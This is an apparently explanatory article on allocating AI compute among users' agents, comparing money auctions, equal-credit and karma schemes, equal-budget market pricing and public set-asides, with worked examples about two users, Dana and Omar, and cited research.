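Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, worries less about the price rule than about who owns the machines. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, cites reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. She argues that under Zuckerberg's plan, a few such companies would still decide how to allocate it. She wants regulators to consider common-carrier duties, under which a company must serve all customers on the same terms, as railways and telephone companies have had to. She also wants companies to disclose how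 much capacity they control, who gets it (including the owner) and on what pricing terms.

A common-carrier rule is compatible with an auction that treats all bidders alike. The rule would stop a provider from giving its own bidding agent more up-to-date prices than outside agents get, and the disclosures would make withheld capacity easier to spot. Neither the rule nor the disclosures would help a user who can't afford to bid.

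### The case for selling priority

The obvious reply to the medical example is that Dana's question still gets an answer on the free tier, only later. American highways offer a precedent, since tolls for express lanes have met less resistance than tolls for entering a city. Elokda and colleagues attribute this to the free lanes alongside, although critics still call the paid ones "Lexus lanes". Manhattan, by contrast, began charging drivers only in January 2025, more than 70 years after Vickrey first worked on congestion pricing for New York, and the peak price was $9 instead of the planned $15.

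Economic theory gives some support to this arrangement. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) finds that offering a public option beside a private market can be the best policy when the people society most wants to help are willing to pay the least. But that paper is about a government. A company that sells speed earns more when its free service is slow, so the defence depends on Meta keeping the free tier good enough for questions like Dana's.

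Auction revenue can also pay for more machines. Daly reports that Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion this year. People who pay 12 cents for a game help buy chips that can answer medical questions for free at other hours. The price also shows when more capacity is worth building. If the next user in line would pay 6 cents for a slot that costs 4 cents to provide, the provider should add that slot. But a provider without competitors may not want to add more, since in the example above its revenue peaks at 500 slots.

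The defenders' best argument is that the alternatives to an auction have serious problems. Without prices, every agent has reason to call its request urgent, and a first-come queue favours the fastest agent. Officials could judge the requests, but they would be slow and might favour their friends. A theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980, which Elokda and colleagues discuss, limits the other options. It covers one-off choices among at least three outcomes, made without money. In such cases, any rule that never rewards lying and never misses a change that would help someone and hurt nobody amounts to picking a user at random and giving that user first choice. Such a rule can't take account of how urgent anyone's request is.

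The theorem doesn't apply when the same people compete repeatedly, because they can give up something later in return for service now.

### Equal credits for every user

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend on computing power or priority. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells. Dworkin judged the result by an *envy test*, which it passes if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

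Suppose Dana and Omar each get 100 credits a week, so Omar's higher income no longer helps him. Dana bids 60 on the medical question. Omar wants to save most of his credits for a deadline on Friday, so he bids 15 on the game, and the medical question goes first.

A bid in credits shows only how a request compares with the same user's other requests. A user with a chronic illness, whose requests are all urgent, gets no more priority than someone whose requests are all trivial. Elokda and colleagues accept this because they doubt that anyone can compare urgency between people. They propose maximising *Nash welfare*, which multiplies users' gains instead of adding them. If Omar exaggerates all his values tenfold, the product rises tenfold for every allocation, so the best allocation stays the same and he gains nothing.

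In a credit system called *karma*, the winners' payments go back to all users in equal shares, so the credits never run out. American food banks already bid for donated food in this way. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the system on 400 people recruited online. Each started with 9 credits and bid against a random opponent in each of 50 rounds. Winning was worth 1 point in an ordinary round and 5 or 9 points in an urgent one. About 90 percent of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped taking part. People bid too much in ordinary rounds, but they still did better than under random allocation if their bids were off by as much as three or four credits on average.

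Bidding well still helps a user, and how much depends on the rules. Suppose ten users share a machine for 1,000 slots and get 100 credits each. One of them, Dana, has a fair share of 100 slots, so her ideal result is the 100 she values most. If every slot costs at least 2 credits, her nine rivals can buy at most 450 slots with their 900 credits. They don't know which slots matter to her, so more than half of her favourites should stay available, and her 100 credits can buy 50 of them. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) recounts this argument, which shows that she is guaranteed half of her ideal result even if all her rivals work against her.

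An agent can do better in a first-price auction by randomizing its bids. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) proved in *Online Resource Sharing* that always making the same bid can guarantee no more than half, because rivals learn what they have to beat. Drawing each bid at random from a suitable range guarantees 59 percent.

Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, removed the need for such tricks. Users only say whether they want a slot, and the provider draws lots among those who do. If *k* users ask, the winner pays

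(8/3) × *k*/(*k* + 1)

credits, which is 1.33 when nobody else asks and 1.78 when one other user does. Over many slots, a user who asks only for the most valuable tenth gets at least 62.5 percent of her ideal result, whatever the others do. No system can promise every user more than about 63 percent when there are many users, because their needs sometimes coincide. For jobs that occupy the machine for many slots in a row, the limit is half, according to *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023).

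Simple rules reduce the advantage of skilful bidding, but a better agent is still better at telling which requests matter, and it may get more done with each slot. If Omar's agent needs half as many tokens as Dana's for the same job, his credits go twice as far. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having access to an agent at all, having a good one and having many. Equal credits per person stop Omar from gaining priority by running a hundred agents, but they don't improve Dana's agent or help someone who has none. Few people pay for a good agent so far. Less than 3 percent of American households have a paid AI subscription, according to a figure Frazier cites.

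For wealth to make no difference, people must also be unable to trade credits for money. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), users can earn credits only by letting others go first. If people could sell credits, Omar could buy his neighbours' and outbid Dana again. Credits with a cash price would also attract fake accounts. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan. Omar could still pay a neighbour to run his requests through the neighbour's account.

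### Equal budgets with market prices

A provider could also give users equal budgets of credits and price each kind of service so that users together want exactly what is available. Economists call the result a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (2021) attributes the idea to a 1974 article by Hal Varian.

Suppose a provider has 10 daytime hours and 20 night hours on a chip. The table shows how many cents each hour is worth to Dana and Omar.

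| | Daytime hour | Night hour |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Dana | 4 | 1 |
| Value to Omar | 20 | 30 |

In an auction for money, Omar wins every hour because he would pay more than Dana for each one. If each of them instead gets 100 credits that can only buy compute, the result changes. Say a daytime hour is priced at 10 credits and a night hour at 5. Dana gets 0.4 cents of value per credit by day and 0.2 by night, so she spends all her credits on the 10 daytime hours. Omar gets 2 cents per credit by day and 6 by night, so he spends all of his on the 20 night hours, which leaves no hours or credits unused.

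| Method | Value to Dana | Value to Omar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction for money | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Half of each kind of hour | 30 | 400 | 430 |
| Equal credits at market prices | 40 | 600 | 640 |

Both do better than they would with an even split of the hours, and neither would prefer the other's share. The total value, measured in money, is 20 percent lower than in the auction, but this is a loss only assuming that a cent matters equally to both of them.

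If credits were for sale, Omar could offer Dana a dollar for hers. Her daytime hours are worth 40 cents to her and $2 to him, so both would gain. Omar would end up with all the hours, as in the auction, but Dana would be paid for giving hers up. In the auction, he would have paid the provider 60 cents in VCG payments and she would have received nothing. Banning sales for Dana's sake is hard to justify here, because she would rather have the dollar. The case for a ban is stronger when someone else depends on the hours, such as her son, or when a salesman's agent could persuade hers to accept a bad deal.

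An agent can gain an advantage here too by misstating its user's preferences. If Omar's agent claims that a daytime hour is worth three times as much to him as a night hour, the market prices become 12 credits for a daytime hour and 4 for a night hour. Dana can then buy only 8.33 daytime hours. Omar gets all the night hours and 1.67 daytime hours, worth 633 cents to him instead of 600. In a market with thousands of users, a single agent would barely affect prices.

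The method also needs something divisible. If Dana and Omar have equal budgets and both want the only slot, no price leaves exactly one buyer, as *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) explains. Both want the slot at any price within their budgets, and neither can buy it at a higher price. Giving one of them slightly more credits solves the problem, and the provider could alternate who gets the extra.

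### Capacity set aside for public use

Neither kind of credit would help the researcher in the rare-disease example, because an equal share is far too small for the job. Goodman suggests that companies building data centres should have to set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, local governments and schools, much as American cable companies had to provide channels for public use. Public projects such as the National AI Research Resource and New York's Empire AI already supply some compute for research.

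A small set-aside can cost little. Suppose the provider with 500 slots and 1,000 users reserves 50 slots for public use. The price of the other 450 rises from 6 to 6.6 cents, and revenue falls slightly, from $30 to $29.70. Paying users' combined gain drops more, from $15 to $12.15. The total cost is $3.15, or 6.3 cents per reserved slot, so the set-aside is worthwhile if the public gains more than that from each one.

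Someone has to decide who qualifies, which brings back the risk of favouritism. An agent's skill at bidding no longer matters, but its skill at writing persuasive applications might. Sharp and colleagues warn that forcing companies to redistribute compute could take it away from large projects that also benefit society. They also warn that a government that guarantees access through a single provider could become locked in to it.

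If a university could resell its slots at 6.6 cents, the set-aside would become a cash grant. The university might spend the money on something it needed more, but the advertiser could end up with the slots. Requiring unused slots to return to the auction would avoid waste without giving anyone a reason to apply for slots just to sell them.

Reserved compute is of little help to people whose agents are too weak to use it well. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that users with weaker agents lose out in negotiations with stronger ones. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to a useful agent, even if others have better ones. They leave open whether a government should run such an agent itself or subsidise private ones. If the government subsidised an agent from the company that sells the compute,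 Dana would again have to wonder whether her agent served her or the company.
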